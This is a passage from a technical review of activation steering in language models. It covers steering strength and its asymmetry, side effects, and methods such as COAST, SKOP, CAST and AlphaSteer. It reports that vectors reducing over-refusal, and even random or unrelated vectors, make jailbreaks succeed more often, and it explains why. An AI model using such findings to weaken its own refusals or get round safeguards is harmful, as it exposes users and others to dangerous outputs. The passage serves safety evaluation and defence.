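Even adding and subtracting the same vector can have very different effects, because the model usually starts near one end of the behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified language model. If pₖ is the unsteered probability of word k, and mₖ measures how strongly the vector favours that word, the steered probability is

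pₖ(α) = pₖ exp(α mₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(α mⱼ)

Suppose a model is about to describe the weather, and we steer it with a vector for enthusiasm. The probabilities below are percentages.

| Word | m | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 42.6 | 2.5 |
| good | 1 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 31.5 | 13.8 |
| splendid | 2 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 25.9 | 83.7 |

Steering by +2 lowers the probability of "fine" by 47 points, while steering by −2 raises it by only 9 points, because it was already 90% without steering.

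As steering strength increases, the probability of the word "good" first rises at the expense of "fine", then falls as "splendid" takes over. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model every word's probability has a single peak like this, except for the words the vector favours most and least. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words within it, which suggests a range of strengths where the concept is clear and the text is still varied. The peak also depends on the prompt. The team confirmed these predictions on eleven real language models.

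Their simplified model covers only the last step, in which activations become probabilities. In a real model, the layers between the steering and the output add further distortions. For example, an artificial neuron that responds only above a threshold of 2 would be off at an input of 1. Raising the input by 3 turns it on, but lowering it by 3 has no effect.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) clearly measures the basic S-shaped response to steering. The experiment steered models along a direction for short or long time horizons, and a two-parameter logistic curve fitted the results almost perfectly, with a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. The fit is probably this close partly because the experiment measured the response with a probe on the final layer, not from the text the models wrote. One version of Gemma 2 2B favoured long horizons so strongly before steering that its response could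 not be measured in a way comparable to the others.

The effect of steering toward refusal also depends on how often the model complied before steering. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), adding one English refusal vector cut harmful compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The paper describes the last two results as partial and links them to weak safety training and scarce data in those languages. But compliance fell by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, about twice the 23-point drop in Belarusian.

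Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are better for comparing pushes from different starting rates, because equal steps along a logistic curve change the log-odds by equal amounts. The log-odds fell by about 3.4 in Belarusian, 2.4 in Bashkir and 2.7 in Tajik. So the vector probably had a somewhat weaker effect in the two languages with high compliance, but much of the difference in the final rates comes from the different starting rates.

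A fair test of symmetry would apply both signs of the vector to the same prompts and score the responses the same way, but studies of refusal rarely do this. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, test one sign on harmless prompts with a phrase search and the other on harmful prompts with a safety classifier. Their scores show that the vector works in both directions, but the two sets can't be compared directly. For the same reason, a ranking of dense and sparse methods at weakening refusal may not hold for strengthening it.

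Adding a steering vector sometimes weakens the concept it was meant to strengthen. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for individual attention heads in three models, covering five concepts. Some of these vectors separated texts with the concept from texts without it very well, yet adding them made the model express the concept less. The reversal was consistent across inputs, so flipping the vector's sign fixed it.

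They could spot such a vector without generating any text, by steering one head and checking whether later heads that also detect the concept moved towards or away from it. Correcting the signs with this check improved an established steering method by 0.9% to 138% in 27 of 30 experiments. They didn't test refusal, and they steered the outputs of selected attention heads rather than the whole residual stream. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) concludes from theory that, under its assumptions, no formula can determine the sign of the effect from the difference vector alone.

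An average can also hide opposite effects on some inputs. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which steering had the intended effect on most inputs but the opposite effect on 3% to 50%, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

### One vector, four behaviours

A steering vector does not always represent a single concept, and a larger coefficient does not always produce more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. At each strength, the vector steers for one task and not for the other three.

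In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third task, unrelated to either.

The two experiments test two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, as Chris Olah of Anthropic described it in 2024. The first is that a vector's length represents the intensity of a concept, and the second is that adding vectors combines their concepts, but neither holds for Hewitt's vectors.

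An obvious objection is that Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with these odd properties in a space with thousands of coordinates, while nobody searches for such properties when averaging activations on harmful and harmless requests. Hewitt anticipates this and replies that averages of activations are also unnatural objects, and that trained vectors generally steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who wants to exclude the counterexamples should define what makes a vector natural.

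That reply is a fair criticism of the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary steering vectors behave like this. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. There is good evidence that refusal vectors produce a steady response over a moderate range of strengths. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal rose with steering strength for every direction tested. But He and colleagues found that refusals peaked and then fell almost to zero at much higher strengths.

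An operator who combines two steering vectors therefore needs to test them together, even if each passed its tests alone. For example, a model steered with both a refusal vector and a vector for a warmer tone may not simply become warmer and refuse more.

### Using the opposite sign to reduce over-refusal

Steering along the directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, at moderate and high strengths. Steering the opposite way should therefore reduce both kinds of refusal, which makes it hard to reduce only the mistaken ones.

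Goyal and Daumé compared five ways of attempting this. Four of them add a vector:

- Difference-in-means subtracts average activations, as in earlier sections.
- A linear probe supplies the weights of a classifier.
- A supervised steering vector is trained to make the desired answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the training goals of the last two, with an added penalty that encourages sparsity.

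The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, instead removes a component from the activations. It finds this component by computing one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, then taking out of the first much of what it shares with the second.

They built the vectors from 256 training examples. The desired examples paired harmless requests, some of them alarming, with helpful answers, while the undesired ones paired alarming but harmless requests with refusals. They also included harmful requests with refusals among the desired examples to protect justified refusals. They chose the strength that gave the largest gap between answers to harmless requests and answers to harmful ones on a validation set.

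Besides checking whether over-refusal fell, they ran three tests of whether anything else had changed, which they call specificity. The first measured general ability using MMLU, GSM8K and fluency. The second used plainly harmful requests. The third put each of 25 jailbreaks in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 prompts.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row shows the unsteered percentages, and the other rows show changes in percentage points. Safety is the share of outputs that Llama Guard 2 did not flag as harmful.

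| Method | Harmless, similar to training | Harmless, new set | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain requests | Safety, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 43 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference-in-means | +8 | +15 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | +32 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | +4 | −21 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
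| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

The first two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests that sound harmful, so a positive number means less over-refusal. All the methods helped except the supervised vector, which made over-refusal worse on the new set. Safety on plain requests changed little, apart from a 10-point drop with the linear probe. Safety under attack fell by 19 to 30 points. (The paper's text describes this as a drop of 35% to 55%, measured as a share of the unsteered score.)

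The other models also became easier to attack. Safety under attack fell by 5 to 18 percentage points on Qwen 2.5 7B (from 60%), 8 to 15 on Llama 3.2 3B (from 92%), and 10 to 16 on Gemma 2 2B (from 60%). The methods that most reduced over-refusal often lost the most safety under attack.

Llama Guard 2, the judge, is a classifier for unsafe text, so the exact figures are uncertain, but its errors are unlikely to explain a fall in all 20 combinations.

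### Did general ability really hold?

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserved general ability. The large exception was Qwen steered with the supervised vector. It lost 29 of its 62 points on MMLU and 17 of its 19 on GSM8K, and wrote far less fluent text. They found no other statistically significant loss on these tests.

The low scores without steering make this result less reassuring. The unsteered Llama model scored 45% on GSM8K here, while O'Brien and colleagues measured 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's 19% is also surprisingly low. Gemma scored zero, mainly because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so no method could lower its score. The researchers say more lenient marking gave similar results with and without steering.

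The MMLU losses on Llama also deserve more attention than they get in the paper. Each test had 500 questions, so the 8-point drop with the supervised vector is about 2.5 standard errors, even without pairing results by question. Most of the changes are small, but the tests could have missed moderate damage to mathematics, and the MMLU losses may reflect some damage to knowledge.

### Why attacks got easier

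Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss of robustness to overlapping activations. When they plotted activations in two dimensions, harmful requests with jailbreak text, which is meant to make a request look innocent, lay close to harmless requests and away from plainly harmful ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in this region will also affect the disguised harmful ones.

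Suppose a model refuses any request whose activation is above 5 on some scale. A plainly harmful request is at 9, a disguised harmful one at 5.5, and a harmless one that sounds alarming at 6. Shifting every activation down by 2 corrects the mistaken refusal, because the harmless request moves to 4. The model still refuses the plainly harmful request, now at 7, but it answers the disguised one, now at 3.5. Any downward shift large enough to get the harmless request answered also gets the disguised one answered, because the disguised one starts lower on the scale.

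This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a plot of two dimensions out of thousands. Other dimensions might still separate disguised requests from harmless ones, as Zhao and colleagues' work on harmfulness suggests. The experiment also did not test whether the prompts that got through were the ones closer to the harmless group.

The starting point may explain much of the contrast on Llama. Safety began at 97% on plain requests, near the flat end of the S-shaped curve, and at 55% under attack, where the curve is steepest. In log-odds, the linear probe lowered safety by about 1.6 on plain requests and 1.3 under attack, and difference-in-means lowered it by about 0.9 and 1.2. The push was therefore about as strong in both cases, but it changed the safety percentage much less on plain requests. These estimates are rough because a score near 97% rests on only a few unsafe answers.

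That can't fully explain Gemma's results. Its safety on plain requests rose by 4 points with every method while safety under attack fell, so the vectors must have affected the two kinds of request differently.

Adding plainly harmful requests to the training examples didn't solve the problem. Results were much the same without them, with losses under attack of 27 to 32 points on Llama. The researchers suggest also tuning on jailbreaks, but warn that this may not protect against new attacks.

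They found a similar pattern in an experiment unrelated to refusal, where they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory, for example when the document named a different winner of a basketball championship. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on such questions rose by 17 to 22 points, and accuracy without a document stayed about the same. But when the document was on a related topic but didn't answer the question, accuracy fell by 21 to 25 points from 46%, because the vector had made the model rely on documents in general, including irrelevant ones.

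Steering designed both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones may work better. In *OPIUM* (2026), a plain refusal vector cut harmful compliance on Qwen 2.5 7B from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless, borderline prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's two-goal method raised full answers to 61.3% and kept harmful compliance at 27.5%. Both figures are about 5 points better than without steering, but the tests used only some 320 prompts, so the gains could be noise. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered only 2 of the points the plain vector had lost. These tests used direct harmful requests, so they don't show whether the method avoids the weakness Goyal and Daumé found.

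### Vectors that have nothing to do with refusal

*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors built from harmless data for goals such as a fixed output format can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests.

If a model already refuses every harmful request in a test, any disturbance that changes its refusal rate can only lower it. When there is room to improve, some vectors do strengthen refusal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the effect of vectors for unrelated traits on the success rate of jailbreaks ranged from a 50-point drop to a 57-point rise. A vector for sycophancy generally made jailbreaks easier, and one for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder.

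The trait's name poorly predicted how its vector would change attack success. Overlap with the refusal direction explained part of the change. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from each vector before adding it, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest survey of how steering one behaviour affects others, in *STEERINGSAFETY*, a framework first called SteeringControl. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on harmfulness, hallucination and bias, one at a time. Three of their five methods add a vector and two remove a component. They measured the effects on 17 datasets, which also cover social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement.

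They summarise the side effects in a single number, which they call entanglement:

E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets that steering wasn't meant to affect. A 12-point change on only one of four datasets gives an entanglement of 6, and so does a 6-point change on each of the four. Improvements count as much as losses, so a high entanglement doesn't necessarily mean that steering did harm.

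Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Social behaviour here includes flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and prolonging the conversation. The highest entanglement among these groups exceeded 10% on Llama and was around 5% on the other two models.

The direction of a side effect could also differ between models. Steering to reduce contradictions with a supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Bias steering changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated. When steering targeted hallucination in one setting meant to limit side effects, Llama became partly jailbroken, much more explicitly biased and less moral in its judgements.

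Reasoning was the most stable area, with entanglement below 2% in every case. This is evidence that steering doesn't always damage reasoning, but the tests used multiple-choice questions, which are poor at detecting damage to long worked answers. The harmfulness experiments also pushed models away from refusal. Steering in the opposite direction doesn't produce equal and opposite effects, so the results can't simply be reversed to predict how strengthening refusal would affect flattery or political answers.

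Siu and colleagues controlled some of the side effects. They normally reject vectors that change the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, and dropping this check often more than doubled entanglement. In the harmfulness experiments, steering only when a detector flagged a prompt as relevant kept the intended effect and reduced entanglement. This method did badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the detector's threshold.

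Other experiments also found modest changes. When Li and colleagues gave their steered models harmful requests without any jailbreak, success rates usually changed by less than 15 points. Most of the changes Goyal and Daumé found in refusal of such requests were even smaller. These results are encouraging for ordinary use, but a model can lose more of its safety on plain requests than on others before the loss becomes visible.

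### What to retest

Anyone who adds a steering vector to a model should retest refusal, even if the vector is for tone or formatting. The most informative prompts are disguised harmful requests that the unsteered model refuses about half the time, because steering can easily move that rate up or down. Plain harmful requests that the model always refuses are much less sensitive, so a test that uses them needs many prompts. If steering raises harmful compliance from 0% to 1%, a test with 100 prompts will miss the change more than a third of the time. It takes about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

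The tests should use the exact sign and strength the operator plans to deploy. They should be repeated if the operator changes either one, adds a second vector, or offers the model in another language. If the strength varies from prompt to prompt, the tests should cover several strengths across the range, including the highest.

The retest should also include harmless requests, since a vector can change over-refusal by accident. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Qwen models, a self-awareness vector reduced over-refusal and made jailbreaks easier. If over-refusal drops after steering for something else, refusal of harmful requests may therefore have weakened too.

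Finally, it is worth testing for unintended changes in flattery, in moral or political answers, and in mathematics problems that need full written solutions. A steered model can pass a multiple-choice test and still treat its users differently than it did before steering.

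## Why steering harms unrelated abilities and how to limit the harm

Steering a model towards refusal lowers its mathematics scores, but steering it towards philosophy does too, so refusal itself is probably not the cause. Two papers from May 2026 offer explanations that could apply to any steering vector. One is that steering disturbs directions the model uses for other tasks, and the other is that it draws attention away from the words the model needs. Each paper also proposes a way to change the steering so that it does less damage.

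Other methods leave the steering itself unchanged and try to apply it only to harmful requests. They have the best refusal results so far, but they fail when a harmful request looks harmless.

### Some directions are more expensive to disturb

Relative perturbation treats all directions alike. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, instead weight each direction by how much the model uses it. If steering changes an activation by δ, the collateral damage is

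D = δᵀΣδ

where Σ is a matrix that records how activations vary on ordinary text. D is also the average of (g·δ)² over ordinary activations g, where g·δ is the dot product. A push is therefore expensive if ordinary activations tend to point along it or against it, and cheap if they are nearly perpendicular to it.

Suppose the ordinary activations are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The squares of the first coordinate average 2, those of the second average 1, and the products of the two coordinates average 1, so Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. We want to move an activation by 1 along the first axis and don't mind how far it moves along the second.

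- The plain push (1, 0) gives products of 2 and 0 with the two activations, so D = (4 + 0)/2 = 2.
- The push (1, −1) gives products of 1 and −1, so D = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The sideways step halves the damage even though it makes the push 41% longer. In general, the least damaging way to move by 1 along a unit vector d is δ = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d), which gives (1, −1) here.

A weighted measure might help explain why dense steering of Gemma 2 9B reduced accuracy in mathematics far less than sparse steering did, even though it moved activations further. However, nobody has computed D for that experiment.

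The opposite ranking is also plausible. Ordinary activations rarely vary in the direction (1, −1), so a push that way produces an unusual activation, which later layers may handle badly. One common measure of how unusual a change is, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, is 1 for the plain push and 5 for the supposedly less harmful one. Only experiments can settle which kind of disturbance matters more.

### COAST

The example leaves out one of the paper's conditions, which is that the activation must keep its original length. Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, looks for the activation x that minimises the damage under two constraints:

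minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α

These methods first scale the activation h to length 1 and restore its original length afterwards. Here α sets how closely h must align with the target direction d, not how far h moves.

With three coordinates, we can picture the possible activations as points on a globe, with d at the north pole. The constraint on alignment fixes a latitude. Plain rotation moves the activation straight north to that latitude. COAST starts from the point where plain rotation stops and moves east or west along the latitude to where the damage is lower. If moving in every direction did equal damage, plain rotation would be the best answer, and COAST would leave it unchanged.

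To estimate Σ, the researchers recorded activations for 100,000 tokens of general web text. An operator could use other text, such as worked mathematics, to protect a particular ability. The researchers also considered building Σ from the features of a sparse autoencoder, but that method needs a dictionary for every steered layer and doesn't account for features that tend to be active together.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the method does the least possible damage if it takes infinitely small steps. In practice they took a single step per token, which made the models 0.9% to 4.0% slower than without steering.

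### Does less collateral damage mean better answers?

Nguyen and colleagues ran two steering methods on Qwen 2.5 14B at many strengths and plotted the damage against accuracy on six benchmarks. The correlation was below −0.9 on all six.

This correlation is weak evidence that the weighting matters. Stronger steering increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so any measure that grows with strength would show a strong negative correlation with accuracy. A test of the weighting would have to compare D with the unweighted length of the push, preferably among interventions of equal length.

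Comparing COAST with plain rotation is more informative, because the two methods differ only in the sideways step. The researchers tested both on four models, using 100 questions from each benchmark, and averaged the results over the full range of strengths. GSM8K accuracy was 0.3 to 2.3 points higher with COAST on all four models. MMLU accuracy was within half a point of plain rotation on each model, and the steering effect differed by −0.7 to +2.1 points. The mathematics benefit is small and may be due to chance, since GSM8K accuracy would still improve on all four models one time in sixteen if the sideways step did nothing.

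COAST was much more accurate than ordinary vector addition, by up to 20% at the same steering effect. Plain rotation nearly matches COAST, so most of that advantage must come from what the two methods share. Both preserve the length of the activations and reduce the push on tokens that have little to do with the target direction.

All of these experiments weakened refusal, so they give no figures for stronger refusal or for over-refusal. COAST reduces the push on unrelated tokens by multiplying the requested alignment, which is at most 1, by the size of the token's current alignment. The result can't exceed the current alignment, so the rule can't make a token that already leans slightly towards refusal lean any further. An operator would have to replace this rule before using COAST to strengthen refusal.

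### How steering can disturb attention

A model also needs to look at the right words. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, argue that steering can prevent this. (This is a different Luo from the one who compared dense and sparse steering.)

In an attention layer, the current token produces a query vector q, and each earlier token j produces a key vector kⱼ. The model scores each earlier token by q·kⱼ, divided by a constant, and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The team studied query steering, which adds a vector r to the queries instead of the residual stream. This changes the score of token j by an amount proportional to r·kⱼ. Attention then moves from some tokens to others, unless all the scores change by the same amount.

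As an example, ignoring the constant, a model working out a bill might have the key (2, 1) for the token "15", (2, 0) for "dollars" and (0, 0.5) for "the". With a query of (1.5, 0), the scores are 3, 3 and 0, so "15" and "dollars" together receive 98% of the attention. Adding the steering vector r = (−1, 1) to the query with a coefficient of 2 changes the scores to 1, −1 and 1, so "the" now receives 47% of the attention, as much as "15".

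Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards seeking power led it to claim wrongly that some maths problems were missing information. In one GSM8K problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that the cost of the pizza wasn't given. On 100 problems, 11% of its answers contained this kind of error, compared with none before steering.

### Key-orthogonal projection

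Removing every part of r that changes the shares of attention would prevent this, but it would also remove the steering, because query steering works only by changing those shares. In the team's tests, most of the steering effect disappeared after they removed directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys.

Their method, SKOP, therefore blocks only one kind of change. On ordinary tasks, attention is very concentrated, with fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens receiving 80% of it. SKOP treats these as focus tokens and the rest as the tail, and tries to stop attention from moving from the focus to the tail:

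1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record the keys of the focus and tail tokens for each attention head.
2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the size of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector.
4. Use the reduced vector only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb focus tokens the most, and the original vector in the others.

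In the example, the differences between focus and tail keys are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), so their main direction is (1, 0). Removing this direction from r leaves (0, 1). With the same coefficient, the scores become 5, 3 and 1, and "15" and "dollars" together keep 98% of the attention. Steering still changes how they share it, and "15" now receives 87% and "dollars" 12%.

The table shows the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model rated power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The other columns are percentages, and the last two are averages over four steering goals. ARC tests school science.

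| Method | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Dense vector in the residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Plain query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

SKOP had almost the same effect on behaviour as plain query steering but lost about 9 points on GSM8K, compared with 53 for plain query steering. Luo and colleagues chose the strengths that maximised the intended behaviour, so the other methods would probably do less damage at milder settings. But in a further test, they shortened the plain vector in the affected heads to the same length as SKOP's. Both versions then scored about 64 on TruthfulQA, while average accuracy on other tasks was 36.4% with the shortened vector and 62.6% with SKOP. SKOP's benefit therefore comes from which directions it removes, not from weaker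 steering.

SKOP also preserved more accuracy than plain query steering in long documents. When the model had to retrieve a fact from about 16,000 tokens of text, its accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with plain query steering and 88% with SKOP.

Preparing SKOP takes less than five minutes on one GPU, and using it adds a negligible delay to each answer. The 4,000 examples used to prepare it included some from GSM8K, which might have raised its score on that test. However, preparing it with examples from other subjects, one subject at a time, gave comparable results.

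The researchers didn't test refusal, and most refusal steering acts on the residual stream, where it changes the queries, the keys, the information attention copies and the neuron blocks at once. However, Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the shares of attention at their unsteered values reduced the effect of refusal vectors by only about 9%. If changes in attention cause much of the lost accuracy, an operator could prevent them and keep most of the added refusal. That would be easy to test by freezing the shares in the same way and measuring accuracy on GSM8K.

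### Conditional activation steering

Even well-chosen steering can worsen a model's responses to harmless requests, which don't need it. In 2024 Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which steers the model only when a request resembles those it should refuse.

CAST uses two vectors. The refusal vector v changes the model's behaviour, and the condition vector c, computed from example prompts, recognises the requests that call for it. In its simplest form, the rule is

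h′ = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

where cos(h, c) is the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the condition vector, and θ is a threshold. For example, with c = (0.6, 0.8) and θ = 0.7, an activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 1, so CAST steers it. An activation of (4, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 and stays as it is. A lower threshold would catch more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The check itself takes almost no computation.

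The model loses no knowledge or reasoning on requests that don't meet the condition, because it runs unsteered on them. Requests that do meet it are still steered at full strength, with all the damage that causes.

### AlphaSteer

In AlphaSteer, a matrix replaces both the fixed vector and the threshold. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the push from the activation itself:

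h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the steering strength. The matrix Δ should map harmless activations to nearly zero, so that steering barely changes them, and map harmful ones to the refusal vector r.

The first requirement depends on finding directions in which harmless activations have little or no component. Let H be a matrix whose columns are harmless activations. For any unit vector u, uᵀHHᵀu is the sum of (u·h)² over all columns h. If that sum is zero, u is perpendicular to every harmless activation. The vectors with this property form the null space of HHᵀ. In practice the sums are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats the smallest ones as zero.

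Let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation in the null space. For a harmless activation h, Ph is close to zero. If we write Δ as WP, where W is any matrix, then Δh = W(Ph) is also close to zero. We can therefore choose W to meet the second requirement.

Let M hold the harmful activations, and let R repeat the refusal vector r once for each of them. W should make WPM as close as possible to R, which is a regression problem:

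minimise ‖WPM − R‖² + β‖WP‖²

The β term discourages extreme values that would fit the examples too closely. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly, without gradual training:

W = RMᵀP(PMMᵀP + βP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse for matrices that don't have one.

Suppose the harmless activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the only harmful example is (3, 2). The second coordinate is zero in every harmless activation, so P keeps that coordinate and discards the first. If β is zero, the regression multiplies r by half of the second coordinate, which adds exactly r to the harmful example and nothing to the harmless ones. A new harmless request at (2, 0.1) receives 0.05r, which is probably too little to matter.

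HHᵀ is the matrix Σ from COAST, apart from a scaling factor. COAST uses it to look for a push that avoids the directions ordinary text uses, while AlphaSteer uses it to select which requests to push. AlphaSteer still pushes those requests along r, however much damage that does.

The researchers built r from the difference between harmful prompts the model refused and harmful prompts it answered. They used 14,000 harmless prompts to find the null space and 2,000 harmful ones, half of them from a collection of jailbreaks, for the regression. They removed prompts that resembled those in the tests.

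### Results for CAST and AlphaSteer

Sheng and colleagues compared both methods with a refusal vector applied to every prompt. They applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the responses. All figures are percentages. "Safe prompts answered" is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered, so a lower figure means more over-refusal. MATH is a set of competition problems.

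| Model and method | Attacks refused | Safe prompts answered | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 | 45 |
| Llama, every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 | 37 |
| Llama, CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no steering | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 | 67 |
| Qwen, every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen, CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 | 0 |
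| Qwen, AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no steering | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 | 44 |
| Gemma, every prompt | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, CAST | 73.0 | 76.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 | 43 |

AlphaSteer raised the share of attacks refused by 44 to 77 points, while over-refusal rose by 3 points at most and accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. This is a much better trade than any of the always-on methods has achieved. (Some of the paper's averages for Llama are up to 3 points off from the figures for the individual attacks, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

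The evidence on side effects is weaker than it looks in the table. Each mathematics score comes from 100 questions, so the tests could easily miss a 5-point loss. The paper has no results for MMLU. The vector applied to every prompt was strong enough to make the models refuse nearly all attacks, and a weaker one would have harmed other abilities less.

AlphaSteer adds one matrix multiplication at each steered layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 17 million entries. Each steered layer therefore adds roughly 0.2% to the computation needed to process a token.

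CAST's scores of zero in mathematics are surprising, since it left over-refusal on XSTest nearly unchanged. Sheng and colleagues attribute the zeros to CAST's condition, which misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests. If they are right, it must have misclassified practically every problem the model could otherwise solve. One possible reason is that mathematics problems resemble neither of the two sets of examples used to build the condition vector, so their similarity to it is largely arbitrary.

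A better threshold or more varied examples might have prevented this, so the zeros don't show that conditional steering must fail at mathematics. In the SKOP experiments, which steered towards other behaviours, CAST scored 41.8% on GSM8K, compared with 14.0% for always-on dense steering and 75.2% without steering. If CAST did as much damage as dense steering whenever it steered, it must have steered more than half of the problems.

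These results suggest that XSTest alone is not a sufficient check on conditional methods. A condition can correctly handle the alarming but safe prompts in XSTest and still trigger steering wrongly on an entire subject unrelated to harm. An operator should therefore also count how often the condition is met on mathematics, code, foreign languages and any other kind of request that users send.

### A separate classifier as the switch

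Many companies already run a safety classifier on incoming prompts and can use its labels to decide when to steer. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with Phi-3 Mini and the WildGuard classifier. They amplified the refusal feature when WildGuard labelled a prompt unsafe, and skipped the sparse autoencoder when it labelled the prompt safe.

When steering was on only for prompts that the classifier labelled unsafe, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 27.6 points, to about 86%. They rose by 37.7 points when steering was always on. The increase was smaller with the classifier because it labelled some unsafe prompts safe, and the model responded to those without steering. However, using the classifier avoided much of the over-refusal and loss of accuracy. The test conditions were favourable, because the developers of WildGuard had trained the classifier on prompts from the same collection.

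The classifier has 7 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Phi-3 Mini. It reads each prompt only once, but this still takes far more computation than CAST or AlphaSteer. The extra computation is small only for a company that already runs such a classifier.

A system that uses a classifier could simply block every prompt it flags instead of steering the model. Steering is better only if the model can still give good answers to the harmless prompts among them. The strongest single-feature setting causes so much over-refusal and loss of accuracy that steering would give users little more help with those prompts than blocking them, so a milder setting makes more sense. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure.

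### Capping activations at the edge of their normal range

Activation capping makes the decision separately for each token. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu and colleagues describe a direction that separates a model's usual character, the helpful assistant, from other characters it can play. Role-play jailbreaks tend to move activations away from the assistant end. The researchers set a floor τ near the low end of the normal range and correct only the activations that fall below it:

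h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v)v

For example, take v = (0.6, 0.8) and a floor of 1. An activation of (2, 1) has a position of 2 along v, so capping leaves it unchanged. An activation of (0.2, −1.4) has a position of −1, so capping adds 2v and moves it to (1.4, 0.2), where its position is 1.

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by roughly half, with little or no loss on tests of ability. Capping requires one dot product, and sometimes a vector addition, for each token and layer.

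How often capping affects ordinary requests depends on the direction. On the assistant direction, ordinary requests are well within the normal range, so the floor rarely affects them. On the refusal direction, harmless requests normally have lower values than harmful ones, so a floor high enough to cause refusals would raise the values of nearly all harmless requests, much like always-on steering. Capping also can't stop a jailbreak that leaves the model in its usual character, such as a harmful question written as a dry technical one.

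### When a harmful request looks harmless

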